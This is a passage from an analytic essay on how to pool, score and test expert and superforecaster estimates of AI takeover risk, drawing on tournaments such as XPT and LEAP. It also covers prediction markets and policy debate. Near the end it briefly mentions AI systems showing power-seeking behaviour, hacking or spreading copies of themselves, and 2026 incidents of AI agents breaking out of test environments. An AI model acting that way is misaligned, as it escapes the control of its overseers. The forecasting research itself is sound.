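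A commenter on the post gave the example of a lottery. Nine people say that a ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a very good buy. Another commenter described a case with similar numbers where the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and give tiny probabilities, but the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the Covid-19 virus. The best rule therefore depends on why people disagree, which can't be worked out from their estimates alone.

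A third commenter simulated experts who all watch the same evidence arrive but stop watching at different times. Those who watch longest tend to give the most extreme probabilities, so averaging log odds works better than averaging probabilities because it gives extreme answers more influence. This result is hard to apply to takeover, where the extreme answers point in opposite directions, because having seen more of the same evidence can't explain both an estimate of 0.1% and one of 90%.

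Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), connects the choice of average to the way forecasts are scored. A quadratic score penalises the squared distance between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the penalty is harsh when an event occurs that was given a tiny probability. Compared with repeating the answer of one of the five people picked at random, reporting the mean improves the expected quadratic score by 0.12 whether or not a takeover happens, and no other answer guarantees as large an improvement. The geometric mean of odds has the same property for the logarithmic score, with an improvement of 0.45. Someone who cares about the difference between 1% and 0.0001% therefore has a reason to average log odds rather than probabilities, while the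 reverse holds for someone who considers both practically zero.

### Extremising

All of these averages fall between the lowest and highest answers. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues point out that averaging treats disagreement as noise, so it can discard information that only some people have. When people hold separate pieces of evidence, the best combined estimate can lie outside the range of their answers. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who start at 50%, find independent evidence against a claim and each arrive at 25%. Each expert's evidence divides the odds by three, so the combined evidence divides them by nine, which gives 10%.

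Extremising tries to recover this lost confidence by pushing a pooled estimate away from 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

which multiplies the log odds by a. If a is greater than 1, the estimate becomes more extreme. One of their two reasons is that random errors pull a mean towards 50%. If the right answer is 99%, errors can push someone's forecast down a long way but up by at most one point. Their other reason applies to medians as well. Forecasters who know that they lack information sensibly give cautious answers, but the group as a whole has more information than any one member.

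On 80 questions about world events, the best value of the extremising constant a for forecasters who rated themselves as relatively expert was 2.43 for the mean and 1.78 for the median. Forecasts from people who rated themselves as less expert needed more extremising, presumably because each person had less of the group's information. Applying the experts' constants to the five takeover estimates would change the mean from 23.2% to 5.2% and the median from 5% to 0.5%.

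This would be justified only if the five people had separate evidence. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) shows that the right amount of extremising shrinks as forecasters share more of their information, and that sometimes the estimate should be moved away from the extremes instead. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) finds that when forecasters have different amounts of information, a small push towards the extremes is more likely to help than to harm. People who estimate takeover risk have mostly read the same arguments, and Carlsmith's reviewers had all just read the same report.

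Extremising away from 50% is also questionable for a rare event. According to *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, the push should more precisely be away from a prior probability, meaning the probability that people would give before seeing their own evidence. In log odds, the rule becomes

result = prior + a × (average − prior)

If a = 1.5 and the prior is 50%, the five people's geometric mean of 6.1% falls to 1.6%. If the prior is 1%, it rises to 14%, because the group's average is then evidence that takeover is more likely than the prior suggests. Election forecasters can take a prior from past elections, but the prior for takeover is a large part of what people disagree about.

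### Weighting people by their performance

The rules so far treat everyone equally, but Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Colson and Cooke (2017) explain how it works in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Experts answer the questions of interest along with test questions from their own field, called calibration questions. The organisers know the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, the experts give a range as well as a best guess.

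The organisers then calculate two scores. Statistical accuracy measures how plausible an expert's misses would be if the stated ranges were right, so someone whose 90% ranges miss seven of ten true values scores close to zero. Information is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight, and each of the others gets

wᵢ = (accuracyᵢ × informationᵢ) / (the sum of these products for everyone above the cutoff)

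The combined estimate is the weighted mean, w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ. If the people who estimated 0.1% and 90% fell below the cutoff, and those who estimated 1%, 5% and 20% got weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the result would be 6%. If only the person who estimated 20% met the cutoff, the result would be 20%.

Under this rule, the expert who does best on the calibration questions can dominate the combined estimate. The rule assumes that skill on those questions carries over to the question of interest, and the weights don't correct for experts who share information. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding because someone has to write good calibration questions and experts have to answer them carefully.

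### Evidence from resolved questions

On questions with known answers, the arithmetic mean usually does worse than more elaborate rules. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a rule that averages log odds and then extremises the result, moving it further from 50%. On forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by over 1,300 experts, the rule beat several widely used alternatives. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* reports that medians and averages of log odds also consistently beat averages of probabilities on the forecasting site Metaculus.

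In Baron and colleagues' data, extremising lowered the Brier score of the self-rated experts' mean forecast from 0.187 to 0.148 and that of the less expert forecasters' mean forecast from 0.196 to 0.139. The Brier score is a quadratic score on which lower is better and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Part of the improvement comes from hindsight, because Baron and colleagues chose the constants that worked best on these same questions. In later research they found cases where the best constant was below 1, presumably because the original judgements were much too extreme.

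Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues measured how each rule affects noise, bias and information, using four years of forecasts from tournaments sponsored by US intelligence. Among untrained people forecasting 30 days ahead, averaging probabilities improved the Brier score by 0.07 by cancelling noise, but worsened it by 0.02 by adding bias and losing information. Averaging on a scale very similar to log odds avoided most of the bias. A more complex Bayesian rule, which estimates how much of the disagreement is noise, did best overall, but it reduced noise less than simple averages did when nearly everyone in the crowd had worked on the same team. Trimming made almost no difference to the superforecasters' results.

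Performance weighting also has a good record. Researchers test it by setting weights with about 80% of the calibration questions and checking how the weighted panel does on the rest. Colson and Cooke found that it beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the count to 42 of 49. The performance-weighted panels were slightly less statistically accurate than equally weighted ones but gave much narrower ranges. To check whether some experts are better than others, Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel. The differences between the real experts were too large to be due to chance. Many experts also judged their own uncertainty poorly. According to *Expert Elicitation*, fewer than a third of those in the first 33 studies were statistically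 accurate.

### Why the evidence may not carry over to takeover

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues analysed tournament questions that were open for at most 180 days, and the longest forecasts they compared were made about two months ahead. They think forecasters are unlikely to have separate information early on, because the news that gives attentive people an advantage mostly appears shortly before the event. A forecast of takeover by 2100 is made decades ahead, so the main argument for extremising, that forecasters have separate information, hardly applies.

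These tests also provide little evidence about how the rules handle very small probabilities. Replacing zeros with 1% makes sense in a tournament, but it removes the answers that make the rules disagree most about takeover. The difference would barely affect the Brier score anyway. If no takeover happens, a forecast of 6.1% scores 0.004 and one of 1.6% scores 0.0003, both tiny next to the typical scores in Baron and colleagues' data. We would need many resolved questions about similarly rare events to learn which rule handles them better.

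Baron and colleagues assume that errors are equally likely to be above and below the best available estimate. They consider this plausible for their questions but acknowledge that it could be wrong. It is a much bigger assumption for takeover, because a persuasive book or a question format can move everyone's estimates in the same direction. When FRI switched from percentages to "1 in X", the public's median estimate of extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000, a shift that no formula could have detected from either set of answers alone.

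Performance weighting has a similar problem. Colson and Cooke note that researchers can rarely observe the quantities that experts were hired to estimate, so nearly all the evidence comes from calibration questions. Organisers could test a takeover panel on AI benchmark scores or company spending, but someone who predicts those well may know little about whether AI systems will seek power. FRI found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so weighting forecasters by short-run accuracy might not give more influence to either the worried or the unworried.

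The median is therefore a sensible default for describing a group's opinion, and the mean is a useful second figure for calculating expected harm. The case for the geometric mean of odds is weaker here than in a tournament, because one careless, tiny answer can shift the result so much. Extremising seems hard to justify.

### What pooling cannot repair

An average has a clear meaning only if everyone estimated the same thing. The mean of Shlegeris's 35% for takeover, Amodei's 25% for a very bad outcome and Hubinger's 10% or more for extinction is at least 23%, but this isn't the probability of any event. Converting them to estimates of the same event would require further assumptions, such as what share of takeovers would kill everyone. The estimates must also assume the same conditions. The Harvard audience assumed that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and averaging their answers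 with unconditional ones would mix opinions about AI with opinions about what governments will do.

Forecasters would still disagree even with clear definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

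An unrepresentative sample is just as hard to fix. Suppose two friends of the person who said 90% join the five and give the same estimate. The median rises from 5% to 20%, the mean from 23% to 42%, and the geometric mean of odds from 6% to 21%. The median is robust to one person's wild answer, but not to organisers inviting too many people from one circle. Surveying more people through the same circle would only make the wrong figure look more precise. Pollsters can correct for such imbalances among voters because a census shows how many people belong to each group, but there is no census of people qualified to judge takeover risk.

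### Experts, superforecasters and split opinions

Merging experts and superforecasters into one panel would hide one of the main findings of the XPT, an eightfold gap between their medians for extinction from AI by 2100. The merged median would also depend on how many people from each group took part. Superforecasters made up 88 of the 117 people who answered, so the median would mostly reflect their views. LEAP reports the two groups side by side. Combining experts from different fields into one median loses little information. Murphy and colleagues found that the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists rarely differed by a statistically significant amount.

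The harder case is FRI's adversarial collaboration, in which the final median was 20% among 11 concerned participants and 0.12% among 11 sceptics. The average of the two medians is about 10%, far from the typical view on either side. A median of all 22 people would depend heavily on the number of people in each group. If every sceptic's answer were below every concerned participant's, the median would become the highest sceptical answer if one more sceptic were added, or the lowest concerned answer if one more concerned participant were added.

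Averaging could even make it unclear whether the estimated risk had gone up or down. Suppose the concerned group's median rose from 20% to 30% while the sceptics' fell from 0.12% to 0.012%. The arithmetic mean of the two would rise from 10% to 15%, but the geometric mean of their odds would fall from 1.7% to 0.7% when converted back to a probability. Neither average would show that the two groups had moved further apart.

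Averaging people's ranges causes a related problem with questions about dates. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts think very unlikely. Averaging their whole probability distributions instead keeps both possibilities. If half of a panel expects AI takeover in the 2030s or never, and the other half expects it after 2200 or never, averaging their dates could give a date in the 2110s, when neither half expects it.

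There is still good reason to combine split opinions when someone has to act. A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety has to settle on one budget. If it thinks the concerned group and the sceptics are equally likely to be right, its own probability should be about 10%. If it gives the concerned group only a 10% chance of being right, its probability should be about 2%. These weights are a matter of judgement, though, and readers can't apply their own if a benchmark publishes only the average. Sarma and colleagues think structured disagreement is more useful than consensus, because decision-makers need to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values.

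### A procedure for a takeover benchmark

The procedure below for aggregating judgements about takeover combines suggestions from the literature, but nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

The organisers would start by defining the outcome and setting the deadlines. They might ask for the probability that, by the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100, AI systems hold decisive power over the world's future and humans cannot take it back. Separate questions would cover mass deaths, gradual disempowerment and humans seizing power with AI, so that nobody has to guess whether these count as AI takeover. The organisers would also say who will decide whether a takeover has happened, although a takeover could leave nobody able to do so.

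Next, they would ask each panelist for a direct estimate and for conditional estimates of the four steps to takeover: capability, opportunity, attempt and failed defences. Engineers study nuclear accidents with a similar structure, the event tree, which Jackson and colleagues describe as starting from one event and branching wherever a safeguard might work or fail. Some of the conditions should involve policy, since Sarma and colleagues argue that a forecast helps decision-makers only if it shows how their choices would change the outcome.

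The organisers would multiply each panelist's own step estimates before combining answers across the panel, because the product of a group's medians can differ greatly from its median total, as it did for the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report. A panelist who answers 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% for the four steps implies a risk of 1.4%. If their direct estimate is 5%, the organisers would show them both figures and ask them to revise one or explain the gap. A good explanation would be that takeover could also happen by a route outside the four steps.

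The organisers would then pool estimates only within groups, such as AI researchers, safety specialists and superforecasters. They would calculate a median and a mean for each group, without extremising. When the probabilities of a question's possible answers must add up to 100%, the mean would be the main figure, as in LEAP, because the medians may not add up to 100%. Every round would also include some short-term questions. Once the answers to these were known, the organisers could separately show the takeover estimates of the most accurate panelists, and readers could decide how much weight to give them.

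The benchmark would include the spread as well as the medians and means. LEAP's charts show the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the experts' forecasts. Publishing anonymised individual answers would be better still, because readers could then combine them with whatever formula they preferred. In LEAP, people could give a range for many quantities. About half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A benchmark should report these separately, because a panel whose members are all unsure differs from one whose members are confident but disagree.

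Finally, the organisers would repeat the same questions on a fixed schedule. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the world in the late 2020s, so quarterly rounds might be reasonable, with extra ones after major incidents. After each round, the organisers would report the change among returning panelists separately from the change in the whole panel. For example, if someone at 30% replaced the person at 0.1% in the original five, the panel's median would rise from 5% to 20% even if the other four kept their estimates the same.

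## Testing estimates of an event that has not happened

A panel can follow a careful procedure and still be wrong. Forecasters normally check their calibration after their questions resolve, meaning that the answers become known. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70 of the 100 days to which they gave a 70% chance of rain. Estimates of the probability of AI takeover can't be checked this way because there is no series of takeovers to count.

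For a single yes-or-no question, the Brier score is

score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's record is the average over many questions. The rule rewards honesty. If an event's real chance is q, someone who answers p should expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is luck, and the first is zero only if p equals q.

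Suppose AI has caused no catastrophe by 2100. Under the Brier score, where 0 is perfect, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 10% scores 0.01. The second score is a hundred times the first, but both are close to perfect, and the outcome is very weak evidence about which forecaster was right. The first forecaster gave it a 99% chance and the second gave it 90%, so it favours the first by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should now favour the first by 52% to 48%.

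It would take about 31 independent questions of this kind, all with the answer "no", to reach odds of 20 to 1, because 1.1 to the power of 31 is about 19. AI takeover provides only one such question. Dividing the century into decades doesn't help, because the combined evidence from all the decades is still a factor of 1.1.

A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favouring the 10% forecast over the 1% forecast by 10 to 1. But if everyone died, nobody could score the forecasts. Every extinction forecast that is scored will therefore have the answer "no", so a forecaster who cares only about the score should answer zero whatever they believe.

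### The XPT's first answers

The main indirect test uses the XPT's short-term questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the outcomes with participants' 2022 forecasts. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the AI results that later occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
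| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by 8.6/2.3, or nearly 4 to 1, which is far stronger evidence than a century without a catastrophe could provide for either group. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1, but that overstates the evidence. The same rapid improvement in language models was behind all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

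But across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. The questions on climate technology help explain why. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture.

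The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat a rule that predicts no change, but it did not beat a rule that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Their success is a poor reason to use them on takeover, because a rule that predicts no change would be right every time until a takeover happened.

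Short-term accuracy did not correlate with views on existential risk, so the superforecasters' skill at forecasting doesn't support their low estimates, and the experts' better results on AI benchmarks don't support their high ones. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence, will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

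### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasts have been more accurate about benchmark results than about the effects of AI in the world. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, most of them early in their careers, predicted how AI would develop during 2025.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
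| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for two benchmarks were almost exact, and only the one for Cybench was 20 points off. But revenue was nearly twice its forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its forecast. An out-of-date starting figure in the survey caused part of the revenue error, though Epoch AI thinks the forecasts would have been far too low even with the correct figure. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high,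 which it did. Many had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help.

These forecasters were unusually worried. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half of the forecasters expected such machines by 2030, and their forecasts for 2025 were about as accurate as those of the other half. One year of accurate benchmark forecasts therefore doesn't show which group is right about the next ten years.

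One test came from mathematics. In August and September 2025, LEAP's panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and people had solved only one. The experts' median estimate was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

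On 20 November 2026, about 14 months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. OpenAI had already solved another of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

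Yet LEAP's question for 2027 may still resolve as "no". Under the rules set out by Murphy and colleagues, it resolves as "yes" only if there are credible reports from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution, and most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible to produce without AI. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the institute's conditions for awarding the prize include an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute has not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes its president as saying that the prize's rules date from "a pre-AI era", though he also praised the announcement as historic.

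If the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) waits for the prize to be awarded, a forecast of 10% for 2027 will score 0.01, which is very good. If it accepts an earlier statement from the prize-giving institute that the problem is solved, the same forecast will score 0.81, which is very poor. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he found the two-year rule and put 2027 at 2% because of it, but gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Other panelists also cited the rule, so the low median for 2027 partly reflects their expectations about the prize-giving institute's procedure.

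The speed still surprised people who weren't thinking about paperwork. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), the median forecast of 17 people was that AI would solve one of the problems in December 2035. That question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Alpöge's proof would not count because he steered the work.

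An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so one such surprise wouldn't discredit a forecaster. But forecasters also underestimated the Olympiad result, the XPT's benchmarks, Cybench and AI revenue. These errors are good evidence that many of them expect AI to improve more slowly than it does, but much weaker evidence about takeover. Someone who accepts LEAP's median forecasts would move to a 10% risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 if they learned that AI progress will be rapid, and faster progress in mathematics gives them no direct reason to go higher.

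### Paying forecasters to predict one another

When a question won't resolve in time, organisers can use reciprocal scoring, as the XPT did for dates after 2030. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes putting skilled forecasters into two groups that work separately and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median. The forecasters might settle on the most accurate answer because it could be a Schelling point, an answer that each person chooses without conferring, expecting the others to choose it too (Astral Codex Ten, *Mantic Monday 11/15*).

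Forecasters who are paid only when they agree can settle on a number that isn't their best estimate. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and winning money only if all three give the same number. They could all write zero, all write the 100 million that a quick search suggests, or all do serious modelling and write 500 million. Once they agree on any of these, nobody gains by switching alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the modelling, and everyone believes that serious modelling leads to the same answer, they can win only by writing 500 million.

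There is fairly good evidence that the method works on ordinary questions. In a randomised experiment, forecasters paid to predict one another's forecasts were about as accurate as forecasters scored on the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy. In a second study, superforecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. Their answers converged on a ranking of the policies that Karger and colleagues think looks sound in hindsight.

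The assumptions behind these results are less likely to hold for takeover. The XPT's experts and superforecasters worked hard but still disagreed after months of discussion. Forecasters may also have knowledge that they can't expect the other group to share. Karger and colleagues answer that if each member of a group of 50 has a 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument applies to an obscure article but not to a confidential test result inside an AI company, which outsiders have almost no chance of finding. An employee who knew of an alarming result and wanted the prize would have to leave it out of their forecast.

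The XPT's median estimates for human extinction from AI are public, so participants in a new tournament could also start from those figures and adjust them slightly. This might win them prizes, and it might make the estimates look more reliable by narrowing their range.

### Trees of early warnings

A conditional tree replaces a question about the distant future with questions that can be answered sooner, like the cruxes in the adversarial collaboration. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% might name a warning event that they think is 5% likely by 2030 and say that its occurrence would raise their estimate to 10%. In 2030, FRI could score the 5% forecast and, if the event has happened, check whether the person raises their estimate to 10%.

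McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. Together, these estimates measure how much people can expect to learn from waiting to see whether the event happens, so an event that would be shocking but is almost impossible scores low.

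The team compared 13 of the questions it drew from the interviews with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions with answers by 2030, the team's were on average nine times as informative as the platforms', a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025).

Even the best of these questions offered only about 6% of the information that a perfect oracle would. It was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response. The second best, at 3.6%, was whether "administrative disempowerment" would occur by 2030. This would count as having occurred if, for example, AI systems kept at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. That is much closer to takeover than most benchmarks are, and journalists and courts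 could establish whether it had happened. Another question is whether, by 2050, developers will have to spend more than $5 million trying to disable an AI system that has shown power-seeking behaviour, such as hacking or spreading copies of itself. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments resemble this, though the cost threshold excludes minor incidents.

The ratings behind the ninefold result all came from eight people, most of them sceptics about AI risk. Experts who were more worried gave more weight to whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI. The ratings also record how people think they would change their minds, and nobody will know whether they do until the questions resolve. Even then, the answers would test only the lower branches of the tree. If a warning event happens and someone raises their estimate to 10%, there is still no way to score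 that estimate.

Researchers can attach such forecasts to the results of capability tests as well. METR (2025) ran a pilot with FRI in which eight experts and ten superforecasters considered what would follow if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. One question was how likely AI progress would then be to speed up more than threefold. Policymakers would learn much more from a research benchmark score if a panel had already told them what it would imply.

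### Coherence checks

If two forecasts contradict each other, at least one is wrong whatever happens. Suppose someone puts takeover by 2100 at 10% and extinction through takeover by 2100 at 15%, though the second can't happen without the first. By their own figures, they should be willing to sell a $100 bet on takeover for $10 and buy a $100 bet on extinction through takeover for $15. They would then lose $105 if AI took over and left people alive, and $5 in every other case.

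Organisers can find other contradictions only by calculation. They can check whether a sceptic gives a higher probability of becoming alarmed later than their present estimate allows, or whether the probabilities someone gives Carlsmith's six premises are consistent with their direct estimate.

Forecasts should also be coherent over time. A panel that expects to be more worried next year should be more worried now, so it shouldn't be able to predict the direction of its own revisions. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that LEAP's experts and superforecasters had raised their estimates of how much AI will change society by 2040. New evidence often causes a single rise like this, but five in a row would suggest that the panel was adjusting too slowly to the evidence.

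Consistency checks don't require an outcome, so researchers can run them on thousands of forecasts at once. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses them to test language models' long-term predictions. The checks can help identify careless forecasters but not accurate ones. A forecaster who gives every kind of AI disaster a probability of zero is coherent, and so is one who gives takeover 90% and keeps their other answers consistent with that.

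### Markets that cannot pay

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. If a share costs 20 cents, traders as a group are treating the event as about 20% likely, and anyone who knows better can make money by correcting the price. This fails for extinction because a share in "extinction" pays nothing if people survive and is useless if they don't. A share in "no extinction" pays in every future in which its owner can spend the money, so even traders who were sure that everyone would die could push the price of "extinction" towards zero.

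Long deadlines can distort the price upward. Suppose "extinction by 2100" trades at 5 cents and a trader is certain that it won't happen. Buying the opposite share for 95 cents would earn 5 cents over 74 years, or about 0.07% a year. A savings account would pay far more, so the trader doesn't buy, and the price stays at 5 cents even if no serious trader believes the probability is 5%.

A bet on takeover could in principle pay out if people survive, the exchange still operates and money still buys things. Suppose traders put the probability of takeover at 20% but think a dollar would be worth a tenth as much to them afterwards. A share that pays $1 if takeover happens is then worth 2 cents to them, and a share that pays $1 if it doesn't is worth 80 cents. The market would show a probability of 2/82, or about 2.4%. An observer who took that price at face value would underestimate the traders'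 probability by a factor of about eight.

Loans avoid part of the problem, since a person who expects extinction can borrow money now and repay more later if everyone is still alive. Apart from ordinary interest, someone who thinks extinction is 10% likely before the repayment date should be willing to repay $111 for every $100 borrowed, compared with $101 for someone who thinks it is 1% likely. Doubts about inflation or whether the borrower will repay would easily outweigh that $10 difference.

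Markets on early warnings can pay out normally, but prices that are conditional on a policy are easy to misread. In an example from Karger and colleagues, a forecaster who is convinced that masks save lives may still predict more pandemic deaths if there is a mask mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying. Similarly, a market might show a higher risk of AI catastrophe if governments halt AI development, only because they would probably do so after a frightening incident. Karger and colleagues would instead ask forecasters to assume that the policy starts immediately and everything else stays the same.

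### Whether governments should use these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, conclude from difficulties like these that governments should ignore such forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology, they argue there are three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic and all three fail here. Past cases don't help, because none is much like losing control of a superintelligent machine. Nor does anyone have a theory of how AI and governments will behave comparable to the one astronomers use to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones. That leaves personal judgement, which they describe as feelings dressed up as numbers.

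Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no ordinary record would reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks, even if a good record on other questions might earn that forecaster trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event and report it, except that one never reports a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the flawless forecaster had the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, it would take around a hundred million.

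The example is correct, but it depends on the mix of questions, since the flaw matters for only one event in a hundred. A test of only rare events would be far quicker. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance was one in a million, they would expect about three to happen. If none did, that would be evidence of about 20 to 1 against the 1% figures. Forecasters could plausibly answer 300 such questions about accidents, epidemics and coups. This would show whether they exaggerate the probability of rare events in general, but it would not test their judgement of AI.

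Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They also argue that logarithmic scoring raises estimates, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% before an event that happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to answer near the top of their range. This argument is weaker, because a forecaster gets the best expected score by answering with the mean of their range, which is also the right probability to bet on.

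Their main objection is political. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a stranger's hunch doesn't qualify. Even a 1% risk to billions of lives seems to justify drastic measures, so a made-up estimate of 1% can do a lot of damage. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They do think forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects are useful, and Narayanan co-wrote the LEAP report.

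A decision about a risk implies a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $50 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that officials value at $100 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the chance is above 0.1%. Officials who accept those figures but reject the rule are acting as if the chance were lower. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, make a similar reply to critics who would rather guard against extreme risks than forecast them. Nobody can guard against every imagined disaster, so the critics have to judge some too improbable to act on.

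Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgements themselves when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that policies should also work well if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the size of the risk.

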